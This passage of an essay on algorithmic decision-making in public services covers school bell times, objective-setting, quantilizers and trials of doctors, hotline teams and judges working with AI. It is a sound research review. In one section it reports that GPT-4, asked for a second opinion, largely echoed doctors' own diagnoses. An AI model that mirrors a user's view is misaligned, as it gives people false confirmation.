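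On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. He wrote in a letter, which appears in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, that the timetable had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended. But the withdrawal meant that most high-school students kept their early starts, and the teachers' union said the news would be hard for schools whose day ended after 4:10.

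Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, co-signed an article criticising the district's process and later met the designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he says they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families were white. The designers had known that some families at every school would be unhappy, but hadn't expected so many to protest. Ito thinks people who understood the plan's aims would have judged it better on the whole. But The Regulatory Review notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, because it thought poorer households would find it harder to adjust.

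Bertsimas and colleagues argue that the protests raised concerns the district could add to the objective. They are right that this was possible. Ito reports that the team could have added limits on extreme cases, such as a school day ending at 1:30, and a penalty for large changes would also have been easy to write. But after 17 community meetings and a survey, nobody had given these concerns enough weight. Survey response rates were also lower at schools with more disadvantaged students. The penalty would also have preserved more of the old inequality by keeping more of the old schedule.

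Officials chose Boston's plan and had nine months to cancel it before it was due to start, so the program was not an autonomous optimiser. If a system had the authority to set the times and had notified schools in August, people would have discovered the same omission when children were already waiting for buses in the dark.

### What supporters of optimisation can answer

Staff also follow proxies, usually without stating them. Boston's old school timetable gave richer neighbourhoods later elementary starts for years, though no one had voted for that. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when a district changes start times school by school, the loudest and best-connected schools may gain most. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that priority categories for housing vouchers reflected a loose mix of ideas about who deserves help, who has local ties and who is ill.

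People can also put numbers on values that seem impossible to compare. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool could identify people whose risk is that high. Other methods might give different estimates, but a legislature could at least debate this estimate.

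Narayanan doubts, though, that agencies can settle their goals before they look at policies. He draws on Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't say in general how much they value, for example, freedom against security. It depends on how much of one they must give up for the other, and they discover this by choosing between actual policies. A formula can allow for a rate of exchange that changes. In the example of the three services, an hour is worth more to a service that has few hours, so the rate changes as the split does. But people may not know what the formula should be until they see what it would do, and a formula can't solve that problem.

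Work on school zones in San Francisco supports Lindblom on this point. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer note that people often struggle to state their preferences before they see feasible zones.

Delarue and Martin seem to have drawn a similar lesson. With Zhen Lian, they developed a different method for San Francisco's start times, described in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. Their program found thousands of reasonable schedules, which policymakers explored with interactive tools before choosing one. According to the Darden School of Business, where Delarue works, the district adopted new times for 2021–22 and saved more than $5 million on buses. San Francisco had an advantage over Boston because a new state law on start times already gave it a reason to change. Since people made the final choice, the case is good evidence for using optimisation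 to find options but much weaker evidence for letting a program choose among them.

Who writes the objective matters too. Narayanan fears that the most persistent party will get its preferred goal, or that programmers will pick whatever is convenient. He gives the example of organ transplants, where, with little public debate, algorithms have prioritised saving the most lives or years of life over other considerations, such as whether some patients deserve an organ more.

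### Optimising less hard

If an objective can't be complete, a designer could limit how far the system pursues it. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a set of normally safe actions, such as those experienced staff might take, and a probability for each. It ranks the actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative probabilities. If planners drew up 1,000 equally likely timetables and *q* were 10%, it would pick one of the best 100 at random.

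Each timetable had a chance of 1 in 1,000 before. Now it has a chance of 1 in 100 or none at all. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely, and so for any kind of harm, including one that nobody thought of,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the staff's choices

If one of the 1,000 timetables has a disastrous flaw that its score doesn't reflect, the quantilizer picks it at most 1% of the time, while a maximiser would pick it every time if it had the best score.

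In the example of the three services, suppose staff are equally likely to give the phone line any whole number of hours from 21 to 40, and split the rest evenly between the other two. With *q* at 10%, the quantilizer gives the phone line 21 or 22 hours. The true worth then averages 17.17, which is far better than the maximiser's 14.1 but slightly worse than the 17.28 that staff average without any optimisation.

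The method also depends on what staff normally do. If their usual choices are harmful, the bound allows up to ten times as much harm at this setting, so it offers no protection against a fault as common as Boston's old inequalities. Nor can the method find a good option that staff would never have considered. A smaller *q* raises the measured score more but weakens the guarantee. If the system makes three choices in a row, each from the top tenth, the factors multiply, and a harmful sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Choosing at random may be acceptable for timetables, but a family would be entitled to ask why an investigator came to its home and not to a similar one.

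### How an agency could find out

An agency can test much of this before it gives a system any authority. It can increase the level of optimisation in steps, as in the table of hours, and at each step check a sample of cases for outcomes that the objective omits. If those outcomes hold steady as the score rises, the omission may be harmless at that level, but once they start to worsen, the agency knows to stop. The sample has to include the highest-scoring cases, because those are the ones the system will select. The agency should also compare the proxy with a separate measure for each group of people, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and look for sudden breaks in the scores around any cut-off after staff and applicants learn the rule.

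To find out whether to select people by risk or by benefit, an agency could offer a service at random to some people on both sides of the threshold. If those at highest risk also gain most, the two rules largely agree and the agency can use the easier one. Otherwise, it has to choose between them openly.

Lindblom's objection can also be tested. A hotline could show parents, social workers and people who grew up in foster care pairs of possible policies, with the expected number of investigations and injuries under each, and ask which they prefer. Analysts would estimate how much weight each person gives to investigations and injuries, then try to predict that person's choices between new pairs. If the predictions succeed and the groups' weights are close, there is an objective that most of them could accept. If a person's weights shift unpredictably from pair to pair, writing a formula would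 be premature. If each person is consistent but the groups disagree, analysts could write a formula for any one group, and choosing between the formulas would be a job for elected politicians.

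## Do people improve on the system's recommendation?

An agency that has settled its objective and has a system that serves it reasonably well still has to decide whether a person should make the final decision in each case. If accuracy is the reason for keeping that person, the final decisions have to be more accurate than the system's own would have been. Most trials test whether people decide better with the system than without it, which is an easier standard to meet.

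Researchers use "augmentation" to mean that a person does better with AI than without it. "Synergy" is harder to achieve, because the person with AI must do better than either does alone. If a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right, a program gets 90%, and the doctor using the program gets 80%, there is augmentation but no synergy. The hospital should give the doctor the program rather than leave the doctor to work alone, but if accuracy were all that mattered, it should let the program make the diagnosis.

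The relevant test is augmentation where the law bars a system from acting alone, as it does at the Colorado hotline, and synergy where someone argues that people should stay in charge because they improve the results.

### Clinicians with a language model

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other doctors marked the answers out of 19 without knowing who or what had written them. The AI was a version of the language model GPT-4, instructed to form its own view of the case, compare it with the doctor's and comment on both.

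Twenty-seven of the doctors could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with the usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They then consulted the AI and could revise their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with the usual resources | 75% |
| Doctors who then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
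| AI alone | 90% in the paper's summary, 87% in its detailed results |

Both groups of assisted doctors clearly beat 75%, but neither beat the AI, a result known as augmentation without synergy. The gap between the assisted doctors and the AI was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. But the AI's score comes from only 30 of its answers, so a real difference of a few points would be easy to miss.

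The 75% is the average for the first answers of the same 43 doctors who then consulted the AI. No separate group worked without the AI throughout, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from looking at the case again.

Some of the doctors' answers got worse after they consulted the AI. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most directly, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

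The AI was also a poor source of second opinions, because receiving the doctor's answer influenced its own, even though it was instructed to analyse the case first. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it hadn't. A doctor who took this agreement as confirmation would be counting their own opinion twice, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect.

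Access to a good model isn't enough to produce even augmentation. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors with an ordinary version of the model showed no statistically significant improvement over doctors with the usual resources, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues followed up with a trial that used the same cases but a customised version of the model, which may explain the better result. Another possible reason is that their doctors had more practice, since only 8% had never used such a tool, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

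Doctors have to question real patients to get the relevant facts, which written cases supply in full. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In randomly selected consultations, an AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer.

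In a trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, when the system's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. Doctors and the system often made the same mistake independently, so the 55.8% alone would greatly overstate the suggestion's influence. The 17-point difference is consistent with automation bias, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

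The benefit in ordinary practice is probably smaller than 12 points, because the doctors without AI weren't allowed to look anything up and the cases were deliberately hard. At least one author is also affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system. Although the study appeared in September 2026, the system ran on GPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4o and the GPT-4 version used in the earlier trial. A stronger model would probably raise the scores of assisted doctors, but it would also raise the AI's own score, so it might not bring synergy any closer.

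### The pooled experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents search for the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and repeat this as new papers appear. The run of 26 October 2026 produced 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing two average scores in one experiment.

The experiments measured different things, from accuracy to speed, so the analysis converts each comparison to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

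*g* = *c* × (average with AI − average in the comparison group) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, and *c* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

People with AI did better on average than people alone (augmentation), with a *g* of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 70% of unassisted people. But people with AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.35, so there was no synergy.

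The same researchers had found this pattern in an earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, and has almost no studies in common with the later analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *g* against people alone (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
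| *g* against the better of the two (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The 2026 figure for synergy is much less certain than the one for augmentation. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual in other ways. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers from the 54 experiments, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

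Comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored higher also biases the result slightly against the combination. Suppose the person, the AI and the two together would each get 80% right in the long run. In a small experiment, the person or the AI may score 83% by luck, and a combination that scores 80% then looks three points worse. This can't explain large losses where the AI is far ahead of the person, but it may account for part of the average loss.

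Results also varied widely, and chance in sampling explains less than 10% of the variation between effect sizes, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular workplace. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but a standard check for missing studies found none.

The analysis excluded experiments with simple predictive models or rule-based aids, so it can't directly show whether scores like the Colorado hotline score or the Public Safety Assessment used in bail hearings help. It is more relevant to an agency that wants an AI agent to read files and draft recommendations. But it measures performance in experiments, so it can't show whether staff keep their skills after years of such work.

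Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were. Experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results on both tests. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less than other participants. The researchers treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments. The features overlap, and with so many comparisons, some would look important by chance.

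AI agents read the papers, so their mistakes are another risk. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company recheck random samples. Its decisions on what to keep matched the agents' for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for 30 papers.

### When the person is the stronger partner

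The 2024 analysis suggests that synergy occurs when people are better than the AI at a task. In those cases, the combination outperformed either alone, with an average *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the task changed but the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

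| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so both tasks left plenty of room for synergy. People seem to have achieved most of the possible gain on the birds, but on the reviews they too often rejected the AI's answer when it was right.

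People can supervise a system well when they know better than it does, but they may make a stronger system's decisions worse. This is a problem for anyone who wants a person to check a system because it is powerful. The studies that Grove and Meehl collected suggest that human supervision often risks making decisions worse when the task is purely to predict from recorded facts.

The result may also depend on how experimenters arranged the work. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with so few experiments this could easily be chance. Synergy also varied with the type of task. The average *g* was −0.27 when people chose from fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, although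 the 0.19 alone is also compatible with no effect. Most of the decisions about families, defendants and patients in these debates are choices from fixed options.

### What happened in Colorado

In the Colorado hotline trial, Grimon and Mills tested a simple score with working professionals. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The researchers randomised whole households, and a family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. When a team looked up a family in the comparison group, the screen showed no score and the team discussed the case as usual. For the other families, teams could choose whether to consult the score.

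The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergencies and avoidable trips to the emergency room, and combined them into an index. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor, adding a visit unrelated to new harm.

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score available | *p*-value |
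|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 17 | 13 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Harm index | 0 | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. By the usual cut-off of 0.05, the fall in injuries narrowly misses statistical significance and the fall in the index narrowly reaches it. Before the trial, the researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit but not how to combine them. They hadn't planned to look at the worst 1% either, so its low *p*-value is weaker evidence than it seems.

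Other results make it more likely that the benefit was real. All six kinds of visit became less common. A temporary fault also kept the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children whose scores should have been available, and those children fared about the same as the comparison group.

Teams that saw the score didn't order more investigations or investigate more of the children with high scores. In both groups, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of a visit. Teams with the score did choose different families, but on some other basis. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score. Nobody visited those families, so visits can't explain the difference. The teams had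 probably become better at recognising which children were safe.

When teams had the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The fall in harm was almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained words like "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score helped by sparing staff the work of adding up a family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. But they can't rule out that seeing any number simply reminded people to think about the past.

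The trial also gives some evidence that the score reduced unequal treatment. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children at similar risk, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### Would the score have done as well alone?

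The Colorado results show augmentation. They can't show synergy directly because there was no algorithm-only group, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if investigators had visited the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Suppose there are 100 children. Staff investigate 30 and the rule would also investigate 30, but only ten children are in both groups.

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
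|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | 10 children: outcome known | 20 children: outcome without a visit unknown |
| Staff did not investigate | 20 children: outcome with a visit unknown | 50 children: outcome known |

Grimon and Mills assumed that going without a visit would not have harmed the 20 children whom only the staff would visit. This favours the algorithm, because it treats the rule's omissions as harmless. For the 20 children whom only the rule would select for a visit, they tried a range of possible benefits.

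With benefits of a realistic size, staff who had the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With much larger benefits, the two did about equally well. The paper's summary nonetheless concludes that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The comparison gives that conclusion some support, because the rule would probably do worse in practice than in its best case. But the estimate couldn't show which did better, and it covers only one crude rule. Nobody tested a system that picked the families who would gain most from a visit.

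Grimon and Mills also asked whether staff should have to investigate every child with the top score of 20. Among children with that score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. Mandatory investigation would therefore have caught many children whom teams missed without the score, but would have added little once teams had it. Allegheny County, which investigates children with high scores by default, may be getting less from that rule than from showing staff the score.

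An algorithm acting alone would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than the staff did, apparently without giving the children any extra protection.

### One judge in Wisconsin

The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a similar design and a much less encouraging result (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and the judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout contained the Public Safety Assessment's scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation for either a cash bond or release on a signature.

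Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, all decided by the same judge. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases even when the judge had not seen it, and in 75.5% when the judge was given the printout. The printout therefore brought only about one extra decision in 18 into line with the tool.

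The judge imposed cash bonds in about as many cases with the printout (243 of 948) as without it (238 of 943). As in Colorado, the tool seems to have affected which people the decision-maker chose more than how many.

A judge can make two kinds of error, releasing someone on a signature who then commits an offence or demanding cash from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can count the second kind directly, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how much the printout changes it. The share of people who would behave if released must be about the same in the groups with and without the printout. So if the printout raises the share who are released and behave, it must lower the share who face a needless cash bond by the same amount.

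In Imai and colleagues' published figures, 22.4% of defendants without the printout got a signature bond and went on to offend, compared with 21.3% of those with it. The share who got a signature bond and didn't offend was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. Together, these differences amount to just under two fewer errors per 100 cases with the printout. With about 950 cases in each group, chance could easily produce a difference twice as large. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no detectable change in errors. The trial therefore gives no sign of a large benefit, but a small one is possible. These results are also interim and cover about 40% of the cases in the full trial.

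Ben-Michael and colleagues had no group in which the tool decided alone, so they calculated the range of results consistent with the data. The tool recommended a cash bond in about 36% of cases, while the judge required one in about 25%. The researchers then varied the weight given to a needless cash bond relative to a missed offence. If a needless bond is at least 1.78 times as bad, the judge's decisions are better than the tool's. Below that, the data don't show which is better. The evidence did not favour the tool at any weight between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an older, openly available language model, and it also recommended cash bonds for too many people.

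They looked for cases where the printout was worth showing and found few. It helped mainly when a defendant had high scores for both missing court and new offences, along with a warning flag for violence. Showing it only in such cases would have prevented about one error in 100.

In the research on bail and sentencing that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. Judges often override it, and few studies can show when those overrides help.

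### What separates success from failure

Defenders of bounded use would expect people to add most when they know things the system doesn't. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the model couldn't see. The Wisconsin judge also had information the system lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and any details lawyers added about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, but this wasn't enough to make the tool useful. The 62 judges who could override a bail algorithm had such information too, and most of them used it badly.

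The two tools may have differed more in how much work they saved people. The Colorado score condensed years of household records that a team had only minutes to search. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts, mostly criminal history, which a judge can read at a glance. If Grimon and Mills are right that the Colorado score freed attention for the current allegation, a tool that summarises a short record would free much less. Neither trial tested this explanation.

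Discussion could be another reason. The Colorado teams had to reach a unanimous decision, so anyone who put too much or too little weight on the score had to persuade the others. In Wisconsin, a single judge read the printout. Other research suggests that groups often use advice better than individuals. In the Colorado data, larger teams seemed to gain slightly more from the score, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the researchers hadn't assigned team sizes at random. One judge is also a very small sample, and another judge in the same courtroom might have gained a lot from the printout or made worse decisions with it.

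Whether the person or the AI is better alone explains the results of the medical trials better than those of the bail trial. In the medical trials, the AI scored higher than unaided doctors, and the doctors improved with it but didn't overtake it, as the pooled experiments would predict. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge seems to have been better than the tool. The 2024 analysis found synergy in such cases, but the trial showed no improvement, possibly because the judge ignored most of the tool's advice, rightly or wrongly. The analysis also averaged over tasks involving bird photographs and hotel reviews, so its findings may not apply in a courtroom.

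Whether a trial counts as a success can depend on the outcome measured. Grimon and Mills found that the tool's benefit to the Colorado teams showed up in hospital records, which neither the hotline nor the algorithm's developers produced. The tool would have seemed useless if they had measured only whether teams followed the score, because teams with the tool were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children. New reports to the hotline fell by about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. The trial was too small to detect even a 15% change in removals into foster care, the event the model predicts.

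The bail trial uses a narrower measure of error, which counts a cash bond as correct whenever the defendant would have offended if released on a signature, even if the cash bond did nothing to prevent the offence. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both options, which would take stronger assumptions to estimate. If a defendant would have offended either way, a judge who chose release on a signature for that reason could have been right, but the trial would count the decision as a mistake.

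Everett's and Cusacovich's trials measured answers to test cases, not effects on patients. A correct diagnosis ranked third on a doctor's list helps a patient only if the doctor then orders the test that confirms it.

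## Does showing the system's reasons help people catch its errors?

People can improve on a system's recommendations only if they can tell which ones are wrong. Bounded use is supposed to help by letting the person who decides see what an answer is based on. But "transparency" covers several practices, and some do little to expose mistakes.

### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose an AI agent at a child-protection hotline reads a family's file and recommends an investigation. The agency could be open about this in four ways.

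| What the agency shows | Example | What it lets someone do |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses AI | A letter tells the family that software helped to assess the report | Ask what the software produced, or ask a person to look again |
| Inputs and known limits | The agent read records up to last Friday and has no access to police files | Look for missing or outdated facts |
| Confidence | The agent is 60% sure that an old report concerns the same child | Check the doubtful matches first |
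| Reasons for one output | The school has reported three injuries since May | Compare each reason with the file |

With disclosure, a family knows there is something to question, though how much of an answer they can demand depends on the law. Disclosure does not help a worker find which sentence in a note is wrong.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends telling users at the start about a model's goals and limitations, so that they know what to expect. The drawback of a general warning is that it applies equally to right and wrong answers.

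*SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about 36 city reports on waste and materials, about 2,800 pages in all, and links its answers to the pages they draw on. Six experts reviewed its answers to 13 questions, and clear sourcing strongly affected how much they trusted the chatbot. The researchers didn't count how many mistakes the citations helped the experts find.

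### Confidence that tracks mistakes

A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still be useless for catching errors. A program that is right 66% of the time and always reports 66% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people tell which third of its answers to reject. To help them do that, the program has to report higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call metacognitive sensitivity. One way to measure this is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. A result of 50% means the confidence is uninformative.

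In their 2025 paper *Beyond Accuracy* (not the paper of the same name about Earth-observation images), Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person worked with one of five versions of the AI for 100 rounds.

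| AI's accuracy | How often its right answers had the higher confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was most informative, people using it did much better than either they or the AI did alone, a synergy absent from most experiments. An AI that was right only 55% of the time was also more useful than a more accurate one whose confidence was less informative. People could have done better still. Someone in the fourth group who followed the AI whenever it was right, and otherwise kept their first answer, would have scored about 84% (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.53), assuming they were as good as usual at the questions the AI got wrong.

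The participants learned the correct answer after every round, so they could learn how much to rely on the AI's confidence. Hotline staff may wait years for such feedback or never get it. The researchers also set the AI's confidence themselves. When they examined 102 versions of older language models, they found that some versions' confidence was far more informative than others'.

### Reasons in a radiology experiment

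A reason gives a person more to check than a percentage does, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Twenty-four worked without AI, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

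| Format of the advice | AI alone | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% right | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% right (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% right | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

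The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They accepted right advice a little more often, and they received more of it, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in part.

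The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other formats. Its advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because it leaves out many of the cases in which advice could have made a difference. The AI was also wrong in only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with a bare diagnosis and seven with the ranked list, which left very few errors to study.

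Another of their results suggests that the radiologists didn't rely much on GPT-4's reasoning. When it reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, 94% of them followed it, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the scan and skipped the explanation. That would be a sensible way to use advice, but it would mean that their own reading of the scan was protecting the patient, rather than the explanation.

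Doctors who saw the ranked list did worst when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so doctors stop looking for others. The AI alone was more accurate than any group of doctors, regardless of format.

The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital couldn't have identified the best one by asking them. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a small study of doctors in nephrology and obstetrics, is another reason for caution about relying on doctors' opinions. The doctors valued the AI's explanations more than its predictions. Their accuracy was 10% higher with the AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, and the three junior doctors did slightly worse with it.

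### Deciding before seeing the answer

Someone who sees an answer first may look only for reasons to accept it. Cognitive forcing functions are designed to prevent this by making people think before they can use the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential early test. In it, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the suggestion before they saw it.

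When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its explanation right away followed its suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. Thinking first raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so thinking first reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong suggestions.

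The think-first designs also brought no overall gain. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. If people gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, they must have lost about five points on the rest, presumably because they rejected some good advice. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does.

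People also rated the think-first designs as more complex. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says participants disliked these designs, although in the published ratings participants were not significantly less willing to use them. Another interviewee, Riva, expects professionals in healthcare or law to tolerate the extra effort better than consumers would.

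Think-first designs may not work even when people tolerate them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three think-first designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a milder difference between people who enjoy such thinking and people who don't. Both groups got better at spotting the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy thinking got significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a substitute.

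The question people are asked to consider also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and took no more mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, yet users thought it more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. A hotline team reviewing an agent's draft could easily try the first question, for example by asking what the draft assumes about who lives in the home.

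### Evidence on both sides

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the recommendation itself is the problem because it fixes people's attention on one option, which the explanation then justifies. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), such a system assesses a skin lesion by ruling out unlikely conditions, then listing the evidence for and against each plausible one, such as melanoma. The radiologists' list also offered several options, but it ranked them and justified each one.

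Miller intends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where an accountable person has time to explore. It would suit a court hearing better than a hotline team that has only minutes for each family.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their program measured how strongly each fact supported an option:

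weight of evidence = log [ *P*(fact | option) / *P*(fact | any other option) ]

If 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of the others do, a fireplace triples the odds that a house is high-priced, so its weight is log 3. A fact that is less common among high-priced houses than among the others has a negative weight and counts against a high price.

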